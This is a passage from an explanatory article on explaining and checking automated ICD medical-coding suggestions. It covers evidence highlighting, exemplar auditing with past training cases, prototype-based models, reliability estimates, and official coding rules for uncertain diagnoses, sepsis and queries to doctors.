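Newer systems based on language models get higher figures, partly because the measures are more lenient. The passages from Zhang and colleagues' model overlapped with the coders' marks in 74.5% of cases, but only 54.2% passed a stricter test that required more than half of the words in the two combined to match. When another language model judged whether the evidence meant the same as the coders', the F1 was 71.9%. *KREL* (2026), which describes a system that checks candidate codes against quotations from the note,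 reports that 90.6% of the system's correct codes had at least one quotation containing the words the coder had marked. That test is easier to pass when the quotations are longer or there are more of them.

### A second set of marked notes

Li and colleagues built another dataset, RD-IV-10, from the 150 MIMIC-IV summaries that medical professionals had marked for them. They released it in August 2025 and presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The annotators received the hospital's ICD-10 codes and looked for everything in the summary that supported them, whereas MDACE's coders chose codes themselves.

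Support was found for 2,223 of 2,422 codes. Li and colleagues attribute most of the other 199 to errors by the hospital's coders, but some of the evidence may have been outside the summary.

One annotator, with a bachelor's degree in medicine, marked all the summaries. A second, with a master's degree, marked some of the codes in 13 of them. Their marks agreed with a token-level F1 of 53.3 and a span-level F1 of 31.6, so they often chose different words or boundaries. A medical degree also doesn't qualify someone as a coder, and the marked examples include Plavix as evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants, although Plavix is an antiplatelet drug and ICD-10 has a separate code for long-term use of antiplatelets.

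Li and colleagues then compared several sources of evidence with the annotators' marks in 64 of the summaries. For entity linking, the researchers matched an existing set of marked medical terms to ICD-10 codes.

| Source of the evidence | Token-level F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.6 |
| Entity linking | 6.3 |
| LAAT's attention | 5.0 |
| PLM-ICD's attention | 4.3 |
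| CAML's attention | 3.1 |

The language models came closest to the expert annotators, but their lead over the attention methods is exaggerated because Li and colleagues highlighted 200 tokens per code for the attention methods, while the annotators marked around 13. PLM-ICD's highlights contained 173,633 tokens in total and the annotators' marks 12,517, so even if PLM-ICD had highlighted every token the annotators marked, its F1 would have been only about 13 out of 100.

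Gemini's lead is nevertheless real. It found 51.5% of the marked tokens by highlighting 27,639 tokens, whereas PLM-ICD highlighted six times as many and found 31.8%. In a separate test limited to the 50 most common codes and 50 tokens per code, Gemini reached 29.4 and PLM-ICD 8.1.

When Li and colleagues added the marks from five summaries to Gemini's instructions as examples, its F1 for the hypertension code rose from 27.0 to 53.8. A hospital could do the same with a few of its own notes, preferably marked by its own coders.

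### Agreement with experts and the classifier's reasons

Gemini received only the note and the code, so its passages cannot show why PLM-ICD suggested that code, no matter how closely they match the experts' passages. Gemini would have received the same request if a clerk had entered the code by mistake.

Li and colleagues ran their deletion tests only on the attention highlights, but a developer can also test whether a passage from Gemini matters to the classifier by removing it from the note and running the classifier again. If the score stays the same, the passage may still be good evidence for the code, but the interface shouldn't present it as the reason the classifier assigned the code. A label such as "supporting text found by search" would be accurate.

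A good search result is often enough for a reviewer who only wants to know whether the patient has heart failure. She needs a faithful highlight when she wants to know how far to trust the model, for example because it keeps suggesting a code she rejects. If the highlights show that a drug name triggers the code, she can expect the same mistake for every patient who takes the drug.

### Highlights for wrong codes

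Reviewers most need help with wrong suggestions, but the tests against marked evidence leave those out. The experts marked evidence only for codes they accepted or received as correct, so there is nothing to compare with the words highlighted for a wrong suggestion. *KREL* gives results for 286 correct predictions and none for the incorrect ones. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong suggestions they left out.

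Studies of highlighted words often include codes that the model failed to suggest, along with those it did suggest. In the test by Beckh and colleagues, the supervised model scored only 374 of the 586 cases at 0.5 or higher. A reviewer using that threshold would not have seen the highlights in the other 212.

A hospital could fill the gap with wrong codes that its own system has suggested. Coders would mark the words in the note that refute each code, such as "ruled out" for pneumonia or "in 2009" for the clot, or record that the note contains no relevant evidence. The hospital could then count how often the system highlights the refuting words, and how often it highlights convincing words in a note that has no relevant evidence.

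Even that would test only the highlights. None of these studies measured whether the highlights help reviewers make better decisions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare coders' speed or accuracy with and without their system. A perfect highlight for the invented patient's heart failure would raise a system's F1 even though the reviewer would have accepted that code without it. Highlighting "Pneumonia ruled out" could change her decision, but it would not count towards the system's score on MDACE because no coder would have assigned the pneumonia code.

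## Comparing a prediction with similar training cases

Highlighted words show a reviewer where to look in a note, but not whether the model has wrongly made the same suggestion for earlier patients. That information is in the training records, which include the hospital's codes. In *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, Schmaltz and Beam (2020) describe a system that finds the word that contributes most to each suggested code, then searches the training notes for words that the model represents similarly. The reviewer sees these past passages, or exemplars, beside the highlighted one and can check whether the hospital assigned the code to those patients.

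### A score for every word

The method requires a network that lets a program trace a code's score back to particular words. Schmaltz and Beam use a convolutional network without CAML's attention:

1. As in CAML, filters slide along the note. Some read one word at a time, and others read three, four or five neighbouring words. The model for the 50 most common codes has 3,100 filters.
2. For each filter *m*, the network keeps only the highest output in the whole note, *g*ₘ, and replaces it with zero if it is negative.
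3. Each code has two weights for every filter, one for the code and one against it. The network multiplies *g*ₘ by the difference between them, *w*ₘ, then adds up the products and a constant, *b*. The sigmoid function turns this total into the score.

Each *g*ₘ comes from one place in the note, so a program can credit its contribution to the words that the filter was reading there. The score of word *n* for a code is

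*s*ₙ = *b* + Σ *w*ₘ*g*ₘ

where the sum covers only the filters whose highest output came from a stretch that includes word *n*.

Suppose that only three filters matter for pneumonia in the invented summary, and that *b* is 0:

| Words with the highest output | Output *g* | Weight *w* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" (first mention) | 2.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| "antibiotics" (first mention) | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
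| "Pneumonia ruled out" | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The total is 0.9, and σ(0.9) is 0.71, the score that put pneumonia on the list. The first "Pneumonia" gets a word score of 1.6, while each word in "Pneumonia ruled out" gets −1.2. Unlike attention weights, these scores can be negative, so an interface could mark "ruled out" as evidence against the code. Schmaltz and Beam mark only words with positive scores, which leaves evidence against the code unmarked.

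### Making the word scores sparse

A network that has learned only from whole notes may spread positive scores over many words. Schmaltz and Beam therefore continue the training with three additional losses, which are penalties that the training tries to reduce. Let *y* be 1 if the hospital assigned the code and 0 if it did not, and let *s*_min and *s*_max be the lowest and highest word scores in the note:

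L_min = −log(1 − σ(*s*_min))

L_max = −*y* log σ(*s*_max) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*s*_max))

L_combined = −*y* log σ(*o*′ + *s*_max) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*o*′ + *s*_max))

L_min pushes the score of at least one word in every note below zero. L_max pushes at least one word's score above zero if the hospital assigned the code, and all of them below zero if it did not. For example, if the invented summary were a training note without a pneumonia code, the score of 1.6 for "Pneumonia" would produce a loss of 1.78. Lowering the note's highest word score to −1 would reduce the loss to 0.31.

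Word scores for different codes are not on a common scale, so ranking codes by these scores could put the wrong ones at the top. L_combined corrects for this with *o*′, a total for the whole note that a second copy of the network's last layer computes. The finished model suggests a code when σ(*o*′ + *s*_max) is above 0.5.

L_max assumes that the summary contains evidence for every code the hospital assigned. When the evidence is in an operation report instead, training rewards the model for giving some other word in the summary a positive score. The extra losses did not worsen the ranking of codes, with precision at five at 0.652 before and 0.654 after. Schmaltz and Beam did not compare the marked words with a coder's evidence, so we don't know whether the sparser highlights are better.

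### Four past cases

The system searches the training notes using a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. Half of the vector describes the word's surroundings, using each filter's average output over the stretches of text that include the word. The widest filters read five words at a time, so this half covers up to four words on either side. The other half contains each filter's highest output anywhere in the note, so it is the same for every word in that note. With 3,100 filters, the vector has 6,200 numbers.

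For the first "Pneumonia" in the invented summary, the surrounding words are "response to intravenous furosemide" and "suspected on admission because". The words "ruled out" are too far away to be included, so they can affect the search only through the second half.

Storing a vector for every word in every training note would take too much space. The system stores one per note for each code that the model predicted or the hospital assigned, always for the word with the highest score for that code. When the model suggests a code for a new note, the system calculates the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the new word's vector to the stored ones. It retrieves the nearest example of each of four outcomes:

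- a true positive, where the model predicted the code and the hospital assigned it
- a false negative, where the hospital assigned the code but the model missed it
- a false positive, where the model predicted the code but the hospital did not assign it
- a true negative, where neither did, so the stored word belongs to some other code.

A softmax over the negative distances then gives each case a weight, which is larger the closer the case is:

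weight of case *z* = e^(−*d*_z) / (e^(−*d*₁) + e^(−*d*₂) + e^(−*d*₃) + e^(−*d*₄))

With invented distances for the pneumonia suggestion, the calculation looks like this:

| Nearest past case | Distance *d* | e^(−*d*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 2.4 | 0.091 | 0.29 |
| False negative | 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| False positive | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.43 |
| True negative | 3.2 | 0.041 | 0.13 |

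In the closest case, the model suggested pneumonia and the hospital disagreed, so the current suggestion goes to closer review. The weight of 0.43 means only that this case is nearer than the other three, not that the suggestion has a 43% chance of being wrong. If all four were equally near, each would have a weight of 0.25. There is also reason to review a suggestion closely when the nearest case is a true positive but is only slightly nearer than the others.

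The reviewer may learn more from the past passage than from the weight. If it reads "treated for suspected pneumonia, later attributed to heart failure", she knows what kind of mistake to look for and will find "ruled out" two sentences later in the current note.

### Results on MIMIC-III

Schmaltz and Beam tested the method on the standard MIMIC-III notes. They mean it as an aid for a person, but they also ran it as an automatic filter to see whether the distances carry any information. The filter drops a suggestion unless the nearest case is a true positive, and a stricter version also requires that case to have more than a certain weight. These are the micro-averaged results:

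| Suggestions kept | Precision, 50 codes | Recall, 50 codes | Precision, all codes | Recall, all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.727 | 0.343 |
| Nearest case is a true positive | 0.784 | 0.501 | 0.785 | 0.263 |
| Same, with a weight above 0.4 | 0.871 | 0.208 | 0.815 | 0.203 |
| Same, with a weight above 0.6 | 0.984 | 0.018 | 0.885 | 0.071 |

Precision rises at every step, so suggestions closer to a true positive are more often right. But at the strictest setting on the 50 codes, where nearly every suggestion is right, the model finds fewer than 2% of the hospital's codes, or about one code for every nine notes.

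The same figures show how well the method would work as a guide to what to review. For every 1,000 codes that the hospital assigned from the set of 50, the model made about 766 suggestions, and 180 of them were wrong. The basic filter removes 127 suggestions, but only 42 of those are wrong. If a reviewer checked the removed suggestions instead of discarding them, she would see these shares:

| Suggestions sent to review | Codes | Share of suggestions she checks | Share of wrong suggestions she sees |
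|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case is not a true positive | 50 | 17% | 23% |
| As above, or its weight is 0.4 or less | 50 | 69% | 83% |
| Nearest case is not a true positive | All | 29% | 44% |
| As above, or its weight is 0.4 or less | All | 47% | 64% |

A random 17% of the suggestions would contain about 17% of the errors, so on the common codes the basic rule is only slightly better than chance. It does better on the full set. Schmaltz and Beam don't compare their methods with reviewing the lowest-scoring suggestions, which also raises the precision of the rest and needs no search of past cases. Their results therefore don't show that the past cases add any information beyond the score.

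Schmaltz and Beam also tried adding the past case to the score. The system multiplies the nearest case's weight by the model's total for that training note, and adds the product to the total for the new note. On the full set, this raised precision from 0.727 to 0.760 and lowered recall from 0.343 to 0.324. But the added number comes from the model's total for the past case, regardless of what the hospital decided. For the pneumonia suggestion, the nearest case is a false positive, so the model's total for it must have been above zero. If it was 1.2, the new total is 0.9 + 0.43 × 1.2, or about 1.4, and a past mistake raises the score from 0.71 to 0.80. Schmaltz and Beam do not recommend the combined score for use, and a hospital should not display it on the screen.

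The method works worst on rare codes. On the full set, the model's macro F1 was 0.040, less than half of CAML's 0.088 by the same calculation, and the basic filter lowered it to 0.029. One reason is that the filter necessarily rejects every suggestion of a code that the model never predicted correctly in training, because there is no true positive to retrieve. The test notes also contain 172 codes that never occur in the training notes, so the model could not suggest them.

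### Eleven suggestions in three notes

Schmaltz and Beam print the output for three randomly chosen test notes, using the model for the 50 most common codes. It made 11 suggestions:

| Note | Suggested code | Marked words | Did the hospital assign it? | Nearest past case | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypertension | "htn" | Yes | True positive | 0.60 |
| 1 | High cholesterol | "high" | Yes | True positive | 0.38 |
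| 2 | Insertion of a breathing tube | "intubation" | No | True positive | 0.33 |
| 2 | Ventilation for under 96 hours | "intubated" | Yes | True positive | 0.39 |
| 2 | Haemodialysis | "hemodialysis" | Yes | True negative | 0.38 |
| 2 | Depression | "depression" | No | True positive | 0.37 |
| 3 | Hypertension | "htn" | Yes | True positive | 0.42 |
| 3 | Atrial fibrillation | "fibrillation" | Yes | True positive | 0.54 |
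| 3 | Urinary tract infection | "uti" | Yes | False positive | 0.37 |
| 3 | Underactive thyroid, unspecified | "hypothyroid" | No | True positive | 0.31 |
| 3 | Long-term use of anticoagulants | "on" | No | False positive | 0.39 |

Some matches connect different terms for the same condition. For example, the word "high" in "high cholesterol" matched "hypercholesteremia" in another patient's history, which a search for the same spelling would have missed.

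The basic filter would remove three suggestions, two of them correct (haemodialysis and the urinary infection). Across the whole test set, two thirds of the suggestions it removed were also correct. Requiring a weight above 0.4 leaves three suggestions, all of them correct.

The second note listed haemodialysis, which filters a patient's blood through a machine, among the procedures, so the code was easy to confirm. But the nearest training case was a true negative. Its stored word was "ij", for the internal jugular vein in the neck, and the next word was "cvvhd", an abbreviation for a continuous form of haemodialysis. The true positive had a weight of only 0.26, the false positive 0.21 and the false negative 0.15. Schmaltz and Beam reasonably present this as a case for a person to decide, though that person would have needed only the current note.

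The past cases also raise doubts about the hospital's coding. The false negative for haemodialysis was another patient with "cvvhd", and that patient did have the code. So the hospital seems to have coded the treatment for one patient and not the other, and the "true negative" may be a patient whose code is missing. The false positive for the urinary infection was a patient whose note describes an E. coli infection treated with two antibiotics, which suggests that the hospital left out the code.

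The hospital's coders most likely omitted the anticoagulant code from both the current note and its nearest past case. The current note says "atrial fibrillation on coumadin", the past one says "a fib on coumadin", and Coumadin is an anticoagulant. But the model's suggestion of the code counts as wrong in both cases. Because the nearest case is a false positive, the system would have warned the reviewer about the current suggestion. The warning would appear to be a success for the method, but a reviewer who trusted it would repeat the coders' omission.

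For the underactive thyroid, however, reading the past case could help. The retrieved patient had hypothyroidism with a goitre (an enlarged thyroid), while the current patient's thyroid became underactive after iodine treatment. ICD-9 has more specific codes for hypothyroidism caused by treatment. A coder who noticed the difference might replace the suggested code, although the nearest case was a true positive and the automatic rule would have kept the suggestion.

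In the second note, the model also missed three of the hospital's five codes. The system retrieves past cases only for codes the model suggests, so the reviewer sees none for those three codes or for the invented patient's kidney failure.

### What the model counts as similar

The distances come from the same filters that produce the score. If the filters hardly respond to "ruled out", a note that rules out pneumonia will have almost the same vector as one that confirms it. The nearest case could then easily be a true positive, and the reviewer would take a real case of pneumonia as support for a wrong code. The check is therefore least reliable when the model misses a distinction like this, which is also when the reviewer most needs it.

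Schmaltz and Beam replaced the model's score for each suggestion with its score for the nearest training case, and F1 on the 50 codes fell only from 0.663 to 0.643. The model therefore scores the two passages similarly in most cases. This seems reassuring but may reflect the dependence described above, since the model would also score them similarly when it is wrong about both.

The network also computes its score without looking up the past cases, so they are not the cause of its suggestion. Schmaltz (2019), who introduced the method to find grammatical errors, warns in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* that it is not suitable for explaining a model "in the formal sense". An interface should therefore label the passages "similar past cases" and not "reasons".

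Because the past cases are in a separate database, a hospital can change them without retraining the model. In the grammar study, Schmaltz added 50,000 correct sentences from news reports to the database and used them to reduce false alarms on a kind of text that the model had not trained on. A hospital could do the same with its overrides. If a reviewer rejects pneumonia for the invented patient, the hospital could add her note to the database as a false positive, to be retrieved for the next patient with a similar note. Staff could also correct the label of the urinary infection case as soon as someone notices the error. Schmaltz and Beam did not test such updates on ICD codes, and a reviewer's mistakes would affect later cases just as correct overrides would.

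### One typical patient per diagnosis

van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, built the comparison into the prediction. Their model, ProtoPatient, has a learned point for each diagnosis, called a prototype. It starts as the average of the training notes with that diagnosis, and training then moves it to wherever it best separates patients with the diagnosis from those without. For a new note, attention picks out the words relevant to the diagnosis and combines them into one vector. The score depends only on the distance *d* between that vector and the prototype:

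score = σ(−*d*)

A distance of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a distance of 1 gives 0.27. No score can exceed 0.5 under this formula, so the scores can rank patients but are not probabilities.

ProtoPatient shows a doctor the prototype by displaying the training patient closest to it. That patient is the same for every note, whereas exemplar auditing looks for new cases each time. For the invented patient, ProtoPatient would show the reviewer a typical pneumonia patient, perhaps with a fever and a positive culture, and she could notice that the invented patient had neither. It would not show her a patient for whom the model had wrongly predicted pneumonia.

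ProtoPatient also estimates risks rather than coding a finished stay, predicting 1,266 broad diagnosis groups from what doctors know when a patient arrives. Its mean AUC-ROC over all diagnoses was 86.9%, compared with 83.5% for PubMedBERT, the language model it builds on, and the gains were largest for rare diagnoses. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from PubMedBERT's 13.4% to ProtoPatient's 21.2%. Much of that improvement seems to come from the attention, because PubMedBERT with the same kind of attention but no prototypes reached 19.7%.

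Two doctors tried the system on 20 patient letters. They looked at the prototypical patients for 23 main diagnoses, found typical signs of the disease in 21, and rated 17 as helpful for deciding on the diagnosis. The less helpful ones included very rare conditions and patients who differed strongly from the one being diagnosed, which follows from having only one prototype per diagnosis. van Aken and colleagues suggest adding more prototypes.

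The doctors also rated the highlighted words for all 203 diagnoses they examined. The words were mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correct predictions and 50 of 71 false positives, so a reviewer will often see sensible-looking evidence for a diagnosis the patient does not have.

### Whether past cases help people decide

Neither study measured reviewers' decisions. Schmaltz and Beam had no reviewers. In the ProtoPatient study, two doctors gave opinions, but there was no comparison group working without the prototypes.

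Research on other medical tasks offers only limited support. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of image-reading models. In several studies, explanations by example were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures, while the effect of highlighted image regions on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. A radiologist can compare two X-rays at a glance, but a coder has to read the passage from the past case and may need more of that patient's record to interpret it.

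*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) shows how a developer can find out whether users understand such explanations. The researchers asked ten cancer specialists to think aloud while assessing a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return and explains its predictions with examples of past patients. They also asked the specialists whether the system was confusing, overwhelming, incomplete, useful or misleading. A hospital could ask its coders the same questions before showing them four past cases on screen. A coder may not know what "false negative" means there, and "The hospital coded this, but the model missed it" would be clearer.

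### Similarity and distance as a measure of reliability

The softmax weights depend only on the differences between the distances. If each of the invented distances for pneumonia were 10 greater, the weights would still be 0.29, 0.16, 0.43 and 0.13, even though nothing in the training data would resemble the note, which a reviewer would want to know.

Later work addresses this. *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (2022) replaces a network's prediction with a weighted vote of the 25 nearest training cases, and uses the distance to the training data to separate more reliable predictions from less reliable ones. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, goes further and puts three quantities into the score itself:

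- Similarity, *q*, is the number of nearest training cases, counted outwards from the closest, that the model predicted correctly and that have the same outcome as the new prediction. The count stops at the first failure.
- Distance, *d*, is between 0 and 1. It is roughly the share of held-out cases that were further from their nearest training case than the new one is.
- Magnitude, *z*, is the network's ordinary total for each outcome.

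The score for outcome *i* is

(2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*ᵢ) / Σ (2 + *q*)^(*d* × *z*_c)

where the sum covers all possible outcomes *c*. For the pneumonia suggestion there are two, that the code belongs or that it doesn't. With totals of 0.9 and 0, the ordinary score is 0.71. The new score depends on the neighbours:

| Situation | *q* | *d* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 nearest cases are all true positives | 20 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
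| The nearest case is a false positive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| The note is further from the training data than any held-out case | Any | 0 | 0.50 |

This method also rejects a prediction outright when *q* is 0, so the pneumonia suggestion would go to a person.

Schmaltz tested the method, which aims to keep only predictions that are at least 95% reliable, on film reviews and factual statements, not on clinical notes. With one language model, it kept about 68% of the film reviews, and 99% of those predictions were right. On social media posts, which differ from the training reviews, it kept fewer than 2%, all of them right. Filtering by the language model's ordinary scores kept 96% of the posts, but only 78% of those predictions were right. A competing statistical method did nearly as well as the new one, with 94% accuracy on the 7% it kept. On the factual statements, the new method kept 12%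 with one language model and none with another.

The method therefore avoids mistakes mainly by not giving an answer. That may be right for a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere, but its coders would have to review nearly everything. Rare codes are a problem here too. The method assumes that each outcome has about the same number of training cases, and *q* can't exceed the number of cases with the outcome, so a code with five examples can't get a *q* above 5. Schmaltz founded a company, Reexpress AI, that develops these methods, and tests by other researchers on clinical codes would be more convincing.

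A more immediate use may be to find errors in the reference codes. Schmaltz (2025) used the reliability estimates in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* to find wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, a carefully checked test for language models. A hospital could list the training notes where the model's prediction looks reliable but disagrees with the recorded code, and have coders recheck those first. The note for the patient with the E. coli infection would be a good one to include.

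### Other patients' text

Exemplars are passages from real patient records. A coder has a reason to read the record she is coding, but may have no reason to read the record of a patient who left the hospital five years ago. Removing names helps, but a short passage about a rare disease or an unusual accident may still identify someone. To show exemplars, a company that trained its model at one hospital would also have to send that hospital's text to every customer, which the MIMIC-III agreement would not allow.

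A hospital could avoid the second problem by filling the database with its own notes. The model would only have to process them once and would not need retraining. The hospital could also hide the text and show only the outcomes and weights, but then the reviewer could not have noticed that the patient with the anticoagulant warning was taking an anticoagulant. ProtoPatient shows only one patient per diagnosis, so staff could read all 1,266 passages in advance and rewrite any that might identify a person. This would be impractical for a system that can show any of 47,000 old notes.

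## Checking a code against the coding rules and finding missing codes

Highlighted words show a reviewer what the doctor wrote, and similar past cases show her what the hospital did before, but she still has to check whether the rules allow her to code the condition. The invented summary names both pneumonia and a deep vein thrombosis, yet the official rules require her to reject both suggested codes. In other cases, the rules require a code that very few words in the note indicate, or a question to the doctor before anyone can assign a code.

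### Pneumonia and the wording at discharge

For hospital inpatients, coders treat an uncertain diagnosis as established if the doctor still describes it as uncertain at discharge. The terms that CMS and NCHS list include "probable", "suspected", "possible", "consistent with" and "still to be ruled out". Their reasoning is that a suspected disease leads to much the same tests and initial treatment as a confirmed one. For outpatients the rule is the opposite, and the coder records the symptoms or abnormal results instead. The same final diagnosis can therefore lead to different codes:

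| Wording at discharge | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | Code pneumonia | Code pneumonia |
| "Probable pneumonia" | Code pneumonia | Code the symptoms or findings |
| "Pneumonia still to be ruled out" | Code pneumonia | Code the symptoms or findings |
| "Pneumonia ruled out" | Do not code pneumonia | Do not code pneumonia |

The invented patient's doctor suspected pneumonia on admission but no longer did by discharge, so the reviewer rejects code 486. Her decision would be harder if a progress note from day 5 still contained "suspected pneumonia", perhaps copied from the admission note. The notes would then conflict, and a coder has to ask the doctor which statement is correct.

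A few diseases are exceptions. Coders may code HIV, Zika and Covid-19 only when the doctor has confirmed them, even for inpatients. The doctor's statement is enough, so the coder does not need to find a positive test.

### Old conditions, symptoms and detail

Under the CMS and NCHS rules, a secondary diagnosis should be coded if it affected the patient's care by requiring clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. Conditions from earlier episodes that have no bearing on the current stay should not be coded, even if the doctor lists them.

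The patient's 2009 clot has resolved, so the code for an acute clot, 453.40, is wrong. The reviewer can replace it with V12.51, the ICD-9 code for a personal history of venous thrombosis and embolism, if that history influenced the patient's care. It often does, because doctors may give a preventive anticoagulant to a bedridden patient who has had a clot before. No such treatment appears in the summary, so the reviewer should check the drug chart for it before adding the code.

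When a patient has heart failure, breathlessness and ankle swelling don't get their own codes, because they routinely accompany it. A model would be wrong to suggest a code for either symptom, even if it highlighted the exact words for that symptom in the note.

The code also has to be as specific as the record permits, but no more specific. The doctor wrote "systolic", which justifies 428.23. If the summary said only "heart failure", a coder could not add "systolic" herself, even if a heart scan showed weak contractions. Doctors often treat pneumonia without identifying the organism, so an unspecified code can be accurate and need not indicate careless coding.

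### Codes that depend on other codes

A multi-label classifier gives each code its own score, but whether a code is right can depend on the other codes in the list. For dementia in Parkinson's disease, the coder needs one code for Parkinson's and another for the dementia, in that order. A "code first" or "use additional code" note in the classification indicates such a pair. If a model suggests only the dementia code, the reviewer has to add the Parkinson's code.

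Under the classification, coders also presume that certain conditions, such as hypertension and heart failure, are related unless the doctor says otherwise. If the invented summary had also listed hypertension, a coder using ICD-10 would assign a code for hypertensive heart disease alongside the heart failure code. An ordinary hypertension code would break the rules, even though it would match the words in the note.

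A program can check some rules without a language model, for example whether a code exists in the current edition and has all its characters. It can also look for pairs of codes with an "Excludes1" note, which normally forbids using the two together. But it should flag these pairs rather than automatically delete one of the codes, because both are allowed when the conditions are unrelated. CMS and NCHS give the example of a patient who grinds her teeth at night and also has psychogenic period pain. An Excludes1 note applies to the two codes, but she can have both conditions. If the record does not show whether two conditions are related, the coder asks the doctor.

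### The creatinine and the doctor

A coder can't make a diagnosis from the creatinine of 2.4 herself, but she has good grounds to ask the doctor about it. ICD10monitor's *Why AI Tools Used in the Revenue Cycle Require Human Oversight*, by the documentation specialist Cheryl Ericson, mentions a rise to 1.5 times the baseline as a common criterion for asking about acute kidney injury. The invented patient's creatinine rose to about 2.2 times its value on admission.

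A question to the doctor should not suggest the answer, particularly when the answer affects what the hospital gets paid. "Can you confirm acute kidney failure?" encourages the doctor to say yes. A better question is: "Creatinine was 1.1 on admission and 2.4 on day 4, and furosemide was held for two days. What diagnosis, if any, explains this?" The doctor may answer that the rise was a minor effect of the drug and not clinically significant, in which case there is nothing to code.

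If the doctor confirms a kidney diagnosis, the coder also has to report whether the patient had it on admission. Her normal first result suggests she did not, but the doctor has to settle any doubt about the timing. A list of suggested codes usually lacks this detail.

Ericson warns that a diagnosis written only in the reply to a query is not part of the medical record, so it also has to be added there. Otherwise, a model later trained on that hospital stay may learn to assign a kidney code from a summary that never names the condition.

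A treating clinician who reviews the codes can interpret the creatinine himself. He still has to write the diagnosis in the record, because clicking "accept" beside a code doesn't count as documentation. He may also need more help than a professional coder with the other rules. For example, he remembers treating the patient for pneumonia and may think that three days of antibiotics justify a code.

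Coders may take a few details from the notes of clinicians who are not responsible for the patient's diagnosis, including the stage of a pressure ulcer from a nurse's record and body mass index from a dietitian's. The diagnoses themselves, such as the ulcer or obesity, must come from the responsible provider.

### Sepsis

Even experts who know the rules can disagree about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Ericson points out that it has no universally accepted definition. An older definition requires only an infection with signs such as fever and a fast pulse. A widely used 2016 definition also requires life-threatening organ dysfunction. ICD-10 fits the older definition better because it has separate codes for sepsis and severe sepsis, and only severe sepsis requires organ dysfunction.

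Suppose a patient has pneumonia, a fever and a fast pulse, and the doctor writes "sepsis". A coder assigns the sepsis code because the doctor's statement is sufficient under the coding rules. An insurer that uses the 2016 definition of sepsis refuses to pay because the patient's organs were working normally. The code correctly reflects what the doctor documented, even though the patient may not have had sepsis.

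Experts can also disagree about the order of the codes. The sepsis code comes first if the patient was admitted with both sepsis and pneumonia, but the pneumonia code comes first if sepsis developed only after admission. Doctors may not recognise until days later that sepsis was present at admission, so two experts can read the same record differently.

The coder must also question the doctor in several other situations. Negative blood cultures do not exclude sepsis, but CMS and NCHS want the coder to ask about them. If the doctor writes "urosepsis", a vague term with no code of its own, the coder must ask what it means. And if the patient's creatinine has risen, the coder can't assume that sepsis damaged the kidneys. She would then be coding the case as severe sepsis, which needs at least two codes, plus one for the organ problem.

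A high score from a model reflects the definition of sepsis that doctors, coders or insurers applied to the training cases, so it does not settle which definition to use. Ericson advises hospitals to ask a vendor about its training data, since claims that a hospital submitted can differ from those that insurers paid. A reviewer can check sepsis suggestions consistently only if the hospital has chosen a definition and written it down.

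### Codes that are not on the list

A reviewer who checks only the codes a model suggests can remove wrong codes but cannot find missing ones. *KREL* reports a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.35 for its system on 500 MIMIC-IV summaries. Removing every wrong code from the system's list would raise precision to 1 but leave recall at 0.35. The summaries had about 15 codes each, so nearly ten per summary would still be missing. The summary may not have supported some of these, but the reviewer could not tell from the list.

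The most direct remedy is for the reviewer to read the note first, write down the conditions she finds, and then compare them with the model's suggestions. She would notice the creatinine because she has not yet seen a list that leaves it out. But a typical MIMIC-III summary takes about six minutes to read at an ordinary pace, which uses up much of the time the model should save. A hospital could limit this method to long stays, expensive cases and a random sample of the rest.

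Listing codes just below the threshold takes less work. Kidney failure, with a score of 0.31, would appear on the list. The interface should present it as a possible question for the doctor, because a coder who accepted it without asking would break the rule on laboratory values. The method can't help when the model gives a missing code a score near zero, as it may for a rare disease.

*KREL* also gives a rough idea of how many extra codes a longer list would contain. On 61 summaries from MDACE, the set with evidence marked by coders, its system first collected many candidates and then narrowed them down:

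| Stage | Codes per note | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 467 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| After ranking | 49 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Final list | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Each summary had about nine correct codes, and a reviewer who checked all 49 ranked candidates instead of the final ten would find less than one more correct code per summary. More than a quarter of the correct codes were missing even from the 467 candidates.

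A second system can search the note independently for codes the first one missed, which helps if the two make different mistakes. A model that proposes too many codes could serve as the second system. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, expert reviewers found that such a model often recognised the right condition even when it chose the wrong code. A coder can correct a wrong code for the right condition more easily than an omission.

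The second system's instructions affect what it finds, though. The language model in *KREL* is not allowed to infer a diagnosis from laboratory results, scans or drugs alone. That is correct for assigning codes, but the system would miss the creatinine result. The hospital therefore also needs a search for findings to ask clinicians about.

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a model that receives the clinical text and a draft set of codes, then asks the one question that would most improve the set. The question can be about a missing diagnosis or a missing detail, such as the side of the body. The model may not mention code numbers, and it must abstain if no question would help. The prompt defines improvement as a higher F1, which measures agreement with the reference codes, so a coder should still check that the question is fair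 before it goes to a doctor.

### Agents that look up the rules

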